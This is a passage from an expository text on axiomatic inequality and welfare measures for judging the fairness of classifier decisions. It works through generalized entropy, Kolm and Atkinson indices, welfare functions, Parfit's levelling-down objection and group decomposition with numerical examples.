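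Tizpaz-Niari, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *How to Gauge Inequality and Fairness*, answer it with a short proof. Take a group whose average benefit is 1 and add one outsider. The outsider changes the overall mean, which multiplies every member's ratio by the same number λ. Now replace the group with another of the same size, average and index. By decomposability the total can't change, whatever benefit the outsider has. So if two groups have the same average benefit and the same average of f(r), they must also have the same average of f(λr). Applied to groups that differ only slightly, this condition restricts the slope of f:

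f′(λr) = A(λ) f′(r) + B(λ).

In words, multiplying all the ratios by λ may multiply the slope by a constant and add another constant, but may not change it in any other way. Powers have this property, because (λr)<sup>p</sup> = λ<sup>p</sup>r<sup>p</sup>, and so does the logarithm, because ln(λr) = ln λ + ln r. Apart from constants, no other functions have it. Integrating the slope to recover f gives r<sup>α</sup>, r ln r or ln r, the three forms in the formulas above. The zero axiom accounts for the "− 1", and the transfer principle fixes the sign.

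Differentiability, population invariance and scale invariance aren't enough for the theorem to hold, although Speicher and colleagues summarize it as if they were. The sum of I<sub>2</sub> and I<sub>3</sub> is smooth and satisfies both invariance axioms and even the transfer principle, but it isn't decomposable and doesn't belong to the family.

Relaxing decomposability allows slightly more indices. In the 1984 paper, Shorrocks required only that the total be computable from the groups' sizes, averages and index values, not that it be a weighted sum. This admits the same family plus any increasing transformation of its members, such as the square root. A transformed index ranks every pair of models as the original does, so the transformation changes how large a difference looks but not which model is more unfair.

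### When someone has a benefit of zero

The formula for α = 0 contains ln(μ/b<sub>i</sub>), which is infinite when b<sub>i</sub> = 0, and negative values of α have the same problem. Under the standard scores every false negative has a benefit of 0, so a single one would make the index infinite. The index stays finite for any α above 0. At α = 1 the expression 0 × ln 0 is undefined, but r ln r approaches 0 as r does, so by convention it counts as 0. A program without this convention may return an error.

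Income statisticians also run into zeros. Li and Reiter (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality*, note that the World Bank's Poverty and Inequality Platform replaces them with 1. That would not work here, because 1 is the standard score for a correct decision and the replacement would erase every wrongful refusal. With a much smaller number, the result depends mostly on the number chosen. If a model wrongly refuses one person in ten and gets the rest right, the index at α = 0 is 0.36 when 0 is replaced with 0.01, and 0.82 when it is replaced with 0.0001. It is better to use a positive α, or to choose scores above zero for a stated reason.

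### What α decides

The axioms don't determine the value of α. Two groups of five people, each with an average benefit of 1, illustrate the effect of this choice. In X, one person is far behind with 0.2 and the other four have 1.2. In Y, one person is far ahead with 1.8 and the other four have 0.8. The last two columns of the table apply the same values of α to a model that judges 20 people under the standard scores and makes one mistake.

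| α | X | Y | One wrongful refusal in 20 | One undeserved favour in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.061 | infinite | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

At α = 0 the inequality in X is nearly three times that in Y. At α = 2 they tie, and at α = 3 Y is the worse of the two. (Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since the scale changes with α.)

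This is because, when two people a fixed short distance apart both have about r times the average benefit, a small transfer between them changes the index in proportion to r<sup>α − 2</sup>. At α = 2, their position relative to the average makes no difference, so a gap below the average counts as much as an equal gap above it. At α = 0, a transfer between people at about half the average counts 16 times as much as the same transfer between people at about twice the average. At α = 3, it counts only a quarter as much.

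With incomes, a high α gives more weight to the very rich. With decisions, the people with the highest benefit scores are those who got something they didn't deserve, so a high α mainly measures favouritism and a low one mainly exclusion. At α = 2, the value in Speicher and colleagues' example, a wrongful refusal adds only slightly more unfairness than an undeserved favour. At α = 1, it adds three times as much as the favour does. Someone who thinks it far worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one will probably find that α = 2 weights the two errors too equally, at least if the scores are equally spaced. They could lower α or change the scores, but doing both without noticing would count the same judgement twice.

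*Decomposable Income Inequality Measures* (Bourguignon, 1979) defines a decomposable measure as one whose within-group part is a weighted average, which requires weights that add up to 1. Jin and colleagues note that this happens only at α = 0, where each group is weighted by its share of people, and at α = 1, where it is weighted by its share of all benefit. Weighting by people seems fairer, because a group then doesn't lose weight for getting little benefit, but the standard scores make the measure infinite at α = 0.

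A model with the same inequality index as a typical economy isn't necessarily as unfair, because the match depends entirely on how the model's decisions are scored. Li and Reiter report a median Theil index of 0.31 for income across 210 economies. Under the standard scores, a model reaches 0.31 by wrongly refusing about 27% of the people it judges and getting everyone else right.

### Should the unit or the zero drop out?

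The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm objected to scale invariance in 1976. He recalled that when the Grenelle agreements of 1968 raised all French pay by 13%, many low-paid workers felt cheated. The same percentage meant far more francs for their bosses. Kolm's alternative is translation invariance, under which adding the same amount to everyone's benefit changes nothing:

I(b<sub>1</sub> + t, …, b<sub>n</sub> + t) = I(b<sub>1</sub>, …, b<sub>n</sub>).

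Cowell notes that this axiom leads to a different class of indices, named after Kolm. In their usual form they are

K(b) = (1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ e<sup>κ(μ − b<sub>i</sub>)</sup>],

where κ is a positive number, and a larger κ puts more weight on the people with the least.

In *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, Subramanian (2016) finds both axioms extreme. Under scale invariance, incomes of 1 and 50 are as unequal as incomes of 2 and 100, although the gap has doubled. Under translation invariance, a destitute person and a millionaire are as unequal as two people with one million and two million.

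Both objections also apply to decisions. Suppose a model wrongly refuses half the people it judges, giving them a benefit of 0, and treats the other half correctly, giving them a benefit of 1. A second model also wrongly refuses half, but it wrongly accepts the rest, giving them a benefit of 2. The second model's benefits are double the first's, so a scale-invariant index gives both models the same value, although the second is wrong about everybody. A translation-invariant index separates these two, but it fails to separate the first model from a third that treats half the people correctly and wrongly accepts the other half. The third model's benefits are half 1 and half 2, each 1 higher than the first's, so the two get the same value even though the third wrongly refuses nobody.

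The usual argument for scale invariance, that salaries shouldn't look more unequal in yen than in dollars, is a good one for incomes, where everyone agrees what zero means. But a benefit has no natural zero, and moving the zero reversed the ranking of the earlier models P (three undeserved favours) and Q (two wrongful refusals). Kolm's index avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the zero is. At κ = 1, it is 0.050 for P and 0.059 for Q, whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 1, 2 and 3.

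With Kolm's index, though, the choice of unit matters again. At κ = 0.5, the index is 0.028 for P and 0.026 for Q, so P is now the more unfair model. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling κ, so an analyst who keeps κ at 0.5 and switches the scores from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 2, 4 reverses the ranking. The analyst therefore has to justify the size of a step between scores, rather than the choice of zero as under scale invariance.

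Subramanian argues that a measure of inequality does not need to be fully independent of the unit. A weaker condition, unit consistency, requires only that changing the unit never changes which of two distributions is more unequal. The standard deviation is unit-consistent and translation-invariant. For decisions, however, it has the drawback of being the same for a model that wrongly refuses 10% of people as for one that does 10% an undeserved favour.

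As a compromise, Subramanian prefers Manfred Krtscha's measure, which is the variance divided by the mean. It rises when all benefits grow by the same proportion and falls when all grow by the same amount. It also satisfies unit consistency and gives somewhat more weight to a wrongful refusal than to an undeserved favour. It ranks P as more unfair than Q for every choice of zero that keeps benefits nonnegative, although the ranking of other pairs of models can still depend on that choice.

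The case for scale invariance in decisions therefore depends on how well one can justify assigning zero benefit to a wrongful refusal. If an analyst can explain why such a refusal leaves a person with nothing, as it arguably does when it means prison, then ratios between benefits are meaningful and the generalized entropy family is a reasonable choice. If the zero was chosen only to keep the formula from failing, it would be wise to check the ranking with a translation-invariant measure too.

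### Does it matter who is refused?

Anonymity seems harmless for incomes but is harder to accept for decisions. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 people. The index is the same whether they live all over the city or all come from one neighbourhood that banks have avoided for decades, though many people would call the second case worse.

Some measures do depend on who gets what. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines equity as each person receiving at least as much as they need, and applies this definition to Australia's Child Care Subsidy. Dividing the budget equally would give about 896 Australian dollars a month for each child, but the government pays a percentage that starts at 90% for families earning up to 83,280 dollars and falls to zero at 533,280. If a poor family and a rich one swapped payments, the amounts paid would be the same, so an anonymous index of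 those payments wouldn't change. But the swap could make a fair outcome unfair by the standard of equity.

One defence of anonymity is that it guarantees impartiality. A measure that can give some people's refusals more weight can also give other people's less, and fairness research set out to prevent such unequal concern. A second defence is that analysts can account for relevant differences between people before they apply the index. Cowell describes how economists divide a household's income by its number of "equivalent adults", which can reflect the members' ages and health as well as how many there are. They apply anonymity only to the adjusted figures. Someone analysing loan decisions could likewise score a wrongful refusal at 0 for a person with no other source of credit and at 0.5 for a person with several.

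This answers the objection when the concern is that refusals harm some people more than others. It is less convincing when the concern is the history of a group. The analyst would then have to state how much worse a refusal is for a member of that group, all else being equal, which is the question in dispute.

Decomposability lets the analyst measure the inequality between groups, but this helps only partly because the between-group term is itself anonymous. If two groups of equal size have average benefits of 0.8 and 1.2, the term is the same whichever group has the lower average. Anyone especially concerned about one group should therefore publish the group averages next to the index.

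Anonymity also creates a problem when people face many decisions. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse a tenth of the same applicants and treat the rest correctly. If the refusals fall on a different tenth each time, everyone is refused once, but if they always fall on the same tenth, those people can't borrow anywhere. At α = 2, every lender's index is 0.056 in both cases. Adding up each person's benefits across all ten lenders before computing the index distinguishes the two, giving 0 in the first case and 0.056 in the second.

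## Choosing axioms for a measure of welfare

An inequality index doesn't measure how much people get overall, so it can improve when some people lose and nobody gains. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four models applied to the same five people. The welfare column below shows the average square root of the benefits, one member of the family of welfare measures they propose.

| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Generalized entropy (α = 0.5) | Average welfare (α = 0.5) |
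|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.884 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.996 |

Both measures rank A above B and C above D, because in each pair the average is the same and the first model is more equal. They disagree about A and D. According to the inequality index, A is perfectly fair and D is not. But welfare is higher under D, because in a switch from A to D the first person loses only 0.02 and the other four each gain between 0.1 and 0.5.

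### The levelling-down objection

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, any change that removes inequality is in one way an improvement. It would then be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if this did nothing for the blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

Most egalitarians also care about how much people have, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall. In *Another defence of the priority view*, Parfit (2012) replies that this doesn't answer the objection, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. Other works, including *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argue that egalitarians can resist the objection.

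Parfit distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns how a person fares next to others, from non-comparative justice, which concerns whether each person gets what they deserve. An inequality index measures only comparative injustice. If a lender wrongly refuses every applicant, the index misses the injustice, because all the applicants are denied what they deserve but none fares worse than another.

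Parfit thinks most people who value both equality and total benefit would prefer a population with half at 199 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 150, but would prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200. The square-root welfare function ranks these populations the same way. Parfit finds it harder to say how low the worse-off half could fall, with the other half at 200, before everyone at 150 would be better, and he sees no principled way to decide. Once someone has chosen α, a welfare function sets this limit exactly, at about 107 for α = 0.5, 112.5 for α = 0 and 120 for α = −1. Parfit suggests that people may hesitate anywhere between 120 and 150. A limit in that range requires an α of −1 or less, well below the values between 0 and 1 that Heidari and colleagues use.

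### Six axioms and what they exclude

A welfare function W assigns a number to each benefit vector, and a higher number means a better result. As with inequality, a short list of axioms rules out all but one family of formulas.

**Monotonicity** requires W to rise when at least one person gains and nobody loses. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) equates this axiom with the levelling-down objection. Monotonicity excludes every inequality index, even with the sign reversed, because a gain for the best-off person alone increases inequality. It also excludes judging a model only by how the worst-off person fares, since a gain for anyone else leaves the minimum unchanged.

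Under the inequality index, the ranking of the earlier models P (three undeserved favours) and Q (two wrongful refusals) depended on the choice of zero. Monotonicity removes this dependence. As long as a wrongful refusal scores below a correct decision and an undeserved favour above it, everyone under P gets at least the benefit of a correct decision, which is the most anyone gets under Q. Every welfare function that is monotonic and indifferent to who receives which benefit therefore ranks P higher, whatever the exact scores.

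By the same reasoning, P also ranks above a model that makes no mistakes, because P's three undeserved favours count as gains. Heidari and colleagues show that approving everyone maximizes welfare in classification, which would mean releasing every defendant, however dangerous. So a high welfare score isn't evidence that people get what they deserve, and a developer has to combine welfare with accuracy, for instance by minimizing errors subject to a minimum level of welfare.

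**Symmetry** is the same as the anonymity axiom. It excludes a function that counts benefits twice for people from a neighbourhood that banks have long avoided, but it allows some weights. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) applies welfare functions to groups and lets the weights represent the groups' sizes, so that splitting a group into equally well-off parts doesn't change the measured welfare.

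**Continuity** means that very small changes in benefits can't cause a jump in the ranking. It excludes leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Leximin ranks the benefits (1.01, 1.01) above (1, 10), and does the same for any equal pair of benefits above 1, however close to 1. But it ranks (1, 1) below (1, 10), because the worst-off people are tied and the second worst-off person has more in (1, 10).

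This loss matters. Moulin (2002) explains in *Cardinal Welfarism* that leximin satisfies independence, common scale and the transfer principle, the three axioms described below, although no numerical function can represent it. It is also the only rule that satisfies the transfer principle and uses only the order of the benefits. Analysts often know that a wrongful refusal is worse than a correct decision but not by how much, and with leximin they would not have to decide. Under the standard scores, leximin picks the model with the fewest wrongful refusals and, if models tie, the one with the most undeserved favours. The drawback is that one fewer wrongful refusal outweighs any number of other changes.

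**Independence of unconcerned people** requires that a person with the same benefit under two models not affect which model ranks higher. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) shows how the worst-off rule breaks this axiom. The rule treats (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) as equally good because the minimum is 1 in both. If the first person's benefit is 11 instead of 1, the minimums become 7 and 3, and the rule ranks the first vector higher, even though that person's benefit is still the same in both vectors. The axiom also excludes measures that weight people by their rank, such as those based on the Gini index.

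Moulin's argument for independence is practical. Without it, people whom the choice doesn't affect could change the result, so an analyst would have to settle exactly who belongs to the population before comparing two models. A bank that accepts the axiom can compare two credit models using only the applicants whom they treat differently. But Endriss warns that the axiom is more demanding than it looks. Someone who thinks a refusal is worse when everybody else gets a loan has a reason to reject the axiom, because they think the outcomes of unaffected people matter too.

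**Independence of common scale** requires the ranking of two models to stay the same when all benefits under both are multiplied by the same positive number. This is weaker than scale invariance, because the value of W may change. It excludes the exponential function, which adds up −e<sup>−b</sup> over everyone. That function ranks (1, 1) above (0.5, 2), but halving all four benefits reverses the order, placing (0.25, 1) above (0.5, 0.5). Adding a constant to every benefit does not change its ranking. An analyst who can justify the size of a step between scores but not the position of zero might therefore prefer the exponential function, for the same reason they might prefer Kolm's index.

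**The transfer principle**, applied to welfare, requires every equalizing transfer to raise W. It excludes the sum of squared benefits, which Moulin describes as actively promoting inequality. Under the standard scores, treating two people correctly gives 1² + 1² = 2, while wrongly refusing one and wrongly favouring the other gives 0² + 2² = 4. The plain sum of benefits is 2 in both cases, so it satisfies only a weaker version of the principle, under which equalizing transfers must not reduce W. Endriss notes that the plain sum is also higher for benefits of 101 and 0 than for 50 and 50.

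### From the axioms to a formula

Heidari and colleagues take the next result from two theorists, Gérard Debreu and William Gorman. The first step is to show that W must rank benefit vectors in the same way as a sum,

w(b<sub>1</sub>) + w(b<sub>2</sub>) + … + w(b<sub>n</sub>),

where w is some increasing function.

Independence makes this possible when there are at least three people. Suppose one person rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and we find the loss to a second person that exactly offsets the gain. By independence, the size of this loss doesn't depend on how anyone else fares. We can therefore use it as a fixed unit and look for other steps, higher or lower on the scale, that it also offsets. If we place these steps end to end, w(b) is the number of steps up to b. Symmetry means that the same w works for everyone, and continuity lets us make the steps as small as we like.

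The second step uses common scale. The rate at which a small gain for one person offsets a small loss for another is the ratio of the slopes, w′(b<sub>1</sub>)/w′(b<sub>2</sub>). If multiplying both benefits by λ is never to change a ranking, it must leave this ratio alone. The slope therefore has to satisfy

w′(λb) = A(λ) w′(b),

where A(λ) doesn't depend on b. Only powers of b do this. Integrating the slope gives a power or a logarithm, and since w has to increase, there are three cases:

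- for α > 0, w(b) = b<sup>α</sup>
- for α = 0, w(b) = ln b
- for α < 0, w(b) = −b<sup>α</sup>

The transfer principle requires a gain to matter less the more a person already has. The value of a small gain to someone with benefit b is proportional to b<sup>α − 1</sup>, which falls as b grows only if α is below 1. At α = 0.5, a small gain for someone with a benefit of 0.25 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone with a benefit of 1. At α = 0 it counts four times as much, and at α = −1 sixteen times. As α falls towards minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin.

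As with generalized entropy, α can't be 0 or less with the standard scores, because all models with at least one wrongful refusal would then tie at a welfare of minus infinity. The tie violates monotonicity, so Cousins relaxes that axiom when someone has a benefit of zero. Heidari and colleagues focus on α between 0 and 1, where the problem doesn't arise.

Because W is a sum, some people's gains can offset other people's losses. At α = 0.5 under the standard scores, a wrongful refusal lowers the sum by 1 and an undeserved favour raises it by 0.41, so three favours more than offset one refusal. A reviewer of the paper by Heidari and colleagues doubted that the measure captures individual fairness, because it requires only a high total, not a high benefit for each person. This objection seems right. The measure is individual in that it ignores groups, but it doesn't guarantee any particular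 person a benefit.

The position of zero also matters. If the scores are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, a wrongful refusal lowers the sum by 0.41 and an undeserved favour raises it by 0.32. A model with one such refusal and two such favours then ranks above a perfect model, but it ranks below one under the standard scores. Within the power family, only the plain sum gives the same ranking wherever zero is placed, and it is unaffected by inequality.

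### What α means in practice

Moulin has a helpful example about sharing a radio. Everyone in a room likes exactly one station, and a person's benefit is the share of the time for which that station plays. With two stations, one with 60 fans and one with 40, maximizing welfare gives these results:

| α | Time for the station with 60 fans | Time for the station with 40 fans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
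| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| −1 | 55% | 45% |
| Leximin | 50% | 50% |

The logarithm gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, which Moulin finds an appealing compromise for musical tastes. If the stations instead carry news from people's home towns, so that listening meets a need, equal time seems fairer. If only one of several sinking boats can be rescued, almost everyone would save the one with the most people on board, which is also the choice under α = 1. The right α may likewise differ between a shop discount and medical care.

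*On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, by Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, also gives a formal argument for the logarithm when dividing goods that can't be split. Among rules that maximize a sum like the one above, only the logarithmic rule guarantees that nobody would envy another person's bundle after a single item was removed from it. But when a stock of goods is divided, one person's gain is another's loss, whereas a lender can correct a wrongful refusal without taking a loan from anyone else.

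### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Heidari and colleagues appeal to the veil of ignorance as well as the axioms. The veil is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the choosers know nothing of their personal characteristics, conceptions of the good or social circumstances, but do know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics.

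Heidari and colleagues ask a developer to imagine being one of the people whom a model will judge, without knowing which one. The fairest model is the one the developer would choose from that position. They assume an equal chance of being each person, and they assume that the chooser dislikes risk, so that a benefit of b has a utility of b<sup>α</sup> with α between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a model is then

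(1/n) Σ b<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>,

which is exactly its average welfare. In the example, A offers a certain benefit of 0.8. D offers a four-in-five chance of at least 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of 0.78, and most people would probably take it.

This calculation is closer to that of Rawls's opponent, the economist John Harsanyi, although Heidari and colleagues call their justification Rawlsian. *Original Position Arguments* explains that Harsanyi thought someone in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely and maximize expected utility. Rawls's difference principle instead favours the option that is best for the worst-off. Gaus (2015) traces that view to the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes and which Rawls relied on in the middle of his career.

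Maximin selects A because the worst outcome is 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D. But the power family ranks A above D only when α is below about −64, which is an extreme aversion to risk.

Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances is easier to defend for a model than for a whole society. A dataset lists a definite number of people, n, so a one-in-n chance of being each of them has a clear meaning. But the assumption then covers only the people in the dataset. For example, a developer who imagines being one of the defendants does not consider the possibility of being the victim of a crime that a released defendant commits.

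### Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality

A deeper objection is that disliking risk and disliking inequality are different attitudes. If people were indifferent to risk, α would be 1, and under the veil argument, benefits of 0 and 2 would be no worse than benefits of 1 and 1. How unfair it is to jail a harmless person would then depend on how people feel about risk, which seems irrelevant.

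A gamble also differs from a distribution in who bears the loss. Someone who loses a gamble had a chance to win. When a model wrongly refuses one person and wrongly favours another, the first gains nothing from the second's luck. Parfit discusses this difference between acts that can affect only one person and acts that affect several in a 2012 article, replying to objections by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve.

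Defenders of the veil can answer that it is only a device for impartial thinking. Heidari and colleagues point out that the more a chooser behind the veil dislikes risk, the more average benefit that person will give up for a more equal distribution. Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality therefore favour the same kind of model, even if they have different sources, but this doesn't show that they imply the same α. Heidari and colleagues cite two experimental studies of people's attitudes to risk and inequality, including one whose title contains the question of whether people are "inequality-averse, or just risk-averse". An analyst who wants α to express a view about fairness should ask people about distributions rather than infer their view from their attitude to bets.

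Another reply does without the veil. Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, develops the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He assumes that an extra unit benefits a person equally however well off they are, but on this view the benefit has less moral importance when it goes to someone who already has more. On this reading, the curve w expresses a moral judgement, not anyone's taste for risk.

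I find no formula for α in the priority view, and there may not be one, so the choice of α remains open to dispute. But the view fits the axioms well. Under independence, a person's claim depends on how much that person has, not on how much others have, and Parfit distinguishes priority from equality in the same way.

### How welfare relates to inequality

The Atkinson index connects the two kinds of measure. With μ for the average benefit and α below 1 but not 0, the equally distributed equivalent (the equal benefit that would give the same welfare) is

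e = [(1/n) Σ b<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup>]<sup>1/α</sup>,

and the Atkinson index is 1 − e/μ. (At α = 0, e is the geometric mean.) Economists usually state the index with the parameter β = 1 − α, so that a higher value means more aversion to inequality. For model D at α = 0.5, e is 0.992 and the index is 0.008. People could therefore give up 0.8% of the average benefit without any loss of welfare if they shared the rest equally.

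Rearranging the definition gives an identity that Cousins uses:

e = μ × (1 − Atkinson index).

Ranking models by e is the same as ranking them by W, so welfare in this family is average benefit with a deduction for inequality. The formula therefore can't settle the philosophical dispute, because an egalitarian can read it as a compromise between two values, equality and total benefit, while Parfit can read it as a single concern for the worse off.

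Heidari and colleagues prove two results about rankings. First, if two models have the same average benefit and α is between 0 and 1, the one with the higher welfare has the lower Atkinson index. This follows from the identity, because μ is the same for both. Under the standard scores, two models have the same average benefit whenever the number of undeserved favours minus the number of wrongful refusals is the same for both. This is true of the two classifiers in the opening example of ten people, because the first makes two errors of each kind and the second makes three of each. At α = 0.5, the first classifier is fairer by both measures, with average welfare of 0.883 compared with 0.824 for the second, and an Atkinson index of 0.221 compared with 0.321.

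Second, for the same α between 0 and 1, the Atkinson and generalized entropy indices always rank models identically, even if the averages differ. Each is a transformation of the other:

Atkinson index = 1 − [1 + α(α − 1) I<sub>α</sub>]<sup>1/α</sup>.

Since α(α − 1) is negative in this range, a higher I<sub>α</sub> always means a higher Atkinson index, so an analyst who only wants to rank the models can use either measure.

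Outside these conditions, welfare and inequality can rank models differently. This can happen when averages differ, as with A and D, or when averages are equal but the values of α are not. The earlier groups X (one person at 0.2 and four at 1.2) and Y (one at 1.8 and four at 0.8) both average 1. Welfare at α = 0.5 is 0.966 for X and 0.984 for Y, so Y ranks higher, but generalized entropy is the same for both at α = 2, the value in Speicher and colleagues' example. Their index and a welfare function with α between 0 and 1 may therefore give different rankings even for models with the same average benefit.

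Heidari and colleagues (2018) trained five kinds of classifier on the COMPAS data and ranked them by welfare at α = 0.8 and by the matching Atkinson index. The two rankings were identical. The average benefits were all between 0.89 and 0.97, which made agreement likely, so the experiment provides little evidence about models whose averages are far apart. For such models, an analyst can publish the average benefit next to the Atkinson index. Readers can then multiply the average by one minus the index to obtain e, and see whether a model ranks higher because its average benefit is larger or because its benefits are more equally distributed.

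## Computing unfairness and dividing it between and within groups

To audit an existing model, an analyst needs each person's true label, predicted label and group, but doesn't need to know how the model works. The analyst first turns each person's two labels into a benefit, then averages the benefits over everyone and within each group, applies the inequality index to the whole list of benefits, and divides the result into a part between groups and a part within them. Speicher and colleagues use the standard scores (0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favour) and set α to 2. The calculations here do the same unless otherwise noted.

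### The ten people again

At this value of α, the index is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their average. The table shows its values for the two classifiers from the opening example.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits in g1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Benefits in g2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Benefits in g3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| Average benefit | 1 | 1 |
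| Variance of the benefits | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Index | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Classifier 2 is therefore the more unfair, by half as much again. (An illustration in the paper prints classifier 1's benefits with the sign reversed, so that wrongful refusals appear as 2 and undeserved favours as 0. The index is still 0.20, because the average is 1 either way, but g2 then looks like the worst-treated group when it is the best-treated.)

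In this example the index is exactly half the error rate, which is 40% for classifier 1 and 60% for classifier 2. If two models judge the same people and accept the same number of them, but one makes more mistakes, its extra mistakes come in pairs of one wrongful refusal and one undeserved acceptance. By the transfer principle, each pair raises the index, so the less unfair model is always the more accurate one when the number of acceptances is fixed. The index gives information beyond the error rate only when models accept different numbers of people or when the analyst splits it by group.

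### Dividing the total

For any division of the population into groups, the generalized entropy index splits as follows:

I<sub>α</sub>(b) = Σ (n<sub>g</sub>/n)(μ<sub>g</sub>/μ)<sup>α</sup> I<sub>α</sub>(b<sup>g</sup>) + [1/(α(α − 1))] Σ (n<sub>g</sub>/n)[(μ<sub>g</sub>/μ)<sup>α</sup> − 1].

The first sum is the within-group part. The second is the between-group part, the value of the index if everyone received their group's average. For classifier 1 this means two people at 1, four at 1.25 and four at 0.75, which gives 0.025. The within-group part takes a little more work:

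| Group | Share of people | Average benefit | Index inside the group | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| g2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.625 | 0.1375 |
| g3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |

The contributions add up to 0.175, and 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.20. So one eighth of classifier 1's unfairness lies between the groups.

At α = 2, each group contributes its variance in proportion to its size, even though g2 has nearly three times the weight of g3, which is the same size. This is because a group's own index divides its variance by the square of the group's average, and multiplying by the weight replaces that average with the overall one.

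Under classifier 2 all three groups average 1, so the between-group part is zero and the whole 0.30 lies within groups. An analyst who looked only at the between-group part would pick classifier 2, although it is more unfair overall. Classifier 2 is wrong about both members of g1, but one mistake is a refusal and the other a favour, so they cancel in the average. Under the standard scores, a between-group part of zero means only that the surplus of favours over refusals is the same share of every group. For anyone concerned with a particular error rate, the scores that isolate it are more suitable.

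### Large groups, small groups and finer groups

Most group measures ignore group size. Speicher and colleagues use an example to show the effect of including it. In the example, 70% of the undeserving people belong to group A and 30% to group B. A correct refusal has a benefit of 1 and a false positive has a benefit of 0, so a group's average benefit is 1 minus its false positive rate.

| False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B | Overall average benefit | Between-group index |
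|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Both rows have a gap of 0.2 and a between-group variance of 0.0084. The index is higher in the first row only because the larger group has the higher error rate, which lowers the overall average. This makes the result sensitive to the scores. If a false positive scores 2, as in the standard benefit function, the index is 0.0014 in the first row and 0.0015 in the second, so the second row is more unfair.

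Weighting by size also makes the index less sensitive to unfairness toward small groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and treats everyone else correctly. The index is 0.005, all of it between groups. If the group made up half the population, the index would be 0.5. The difference in average benefits between the groups would be 1 in both cases, so an analyst should publish that difference as well as the index.

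The choice of groups matters too. Take classifier 2 and suppose that the odd-numbered people are women and the even-numbered people men.

| Groups | Between-group part | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| g1, g2, g3 | 0 | 0% |
| Women, men | 0.02 | 7% |
| Women in g1, men in g1, and so on (six groups) | 0.20 | 67% |
| Each person alone | 0.30 | 100% |

The total stays at 0.30 throughout. When an analyst splits a group, any difference between the averages of its subgroups moves from the within-group part to the between-group part, and nothing moves the other way. Speicher and colleagues prove that crossing groups like this therefore never lowers the between-group part. The first two rows would reassure most auditors, yet women in g1 average 0 and men in g1 average 2. Speicher and colleagues use Michael Kearns and colleagues' term "fairness gerrymandering" for models that look fair between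 broad groups but treat such subgroups unfairly.

Some of the increase would occur even if group membership were unrelated to benefit. When n people are assigned to k groups at random, the between-group share at α = 2 averages (k − 1)/(n − 1). For ten people in six groups that is 56%, so a share of 67% is not surprising. An analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and see how often chance produces a share at least as large as the observed one.

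### Why accepting everyone scores so well

With perfect information, a model can be both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. Speicher and colleagues prove that if the developer may also reverse all of a model's decisions, a model with an index of zero is available exactly when a model without mistakes is. An index of zero means that everyone has the same benefit. If that benefit is 1, the model makes no mistakes. If it is 0 or 2, every decision is wrong, so reversing them all makes them all correct.

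Real models can't tell everyone apart. Suppose 100 people have identical features and 40 of them deserve the favourable decision. The most accurate rule refuses all of them, which leaves 40 people with a benefit of 0 and 60 with a benefit of 1. Doubling these benefits gives 40 people with 0 and 60 with 2, and by scale invariance the index stays the same. Moving one unit from 24 of the people with 2 to 24 of those with 0 gives 16 people with 0, 48 with 1 and 36 with 2, and by the transfer principle this lowers the index. Accepting each person at random with a 60% chance gives the same distribution on average. Random acceptance at this rate therefore counts as fairer than the most accurate rule under every index that satisfies these axioms, whatever the value of α.

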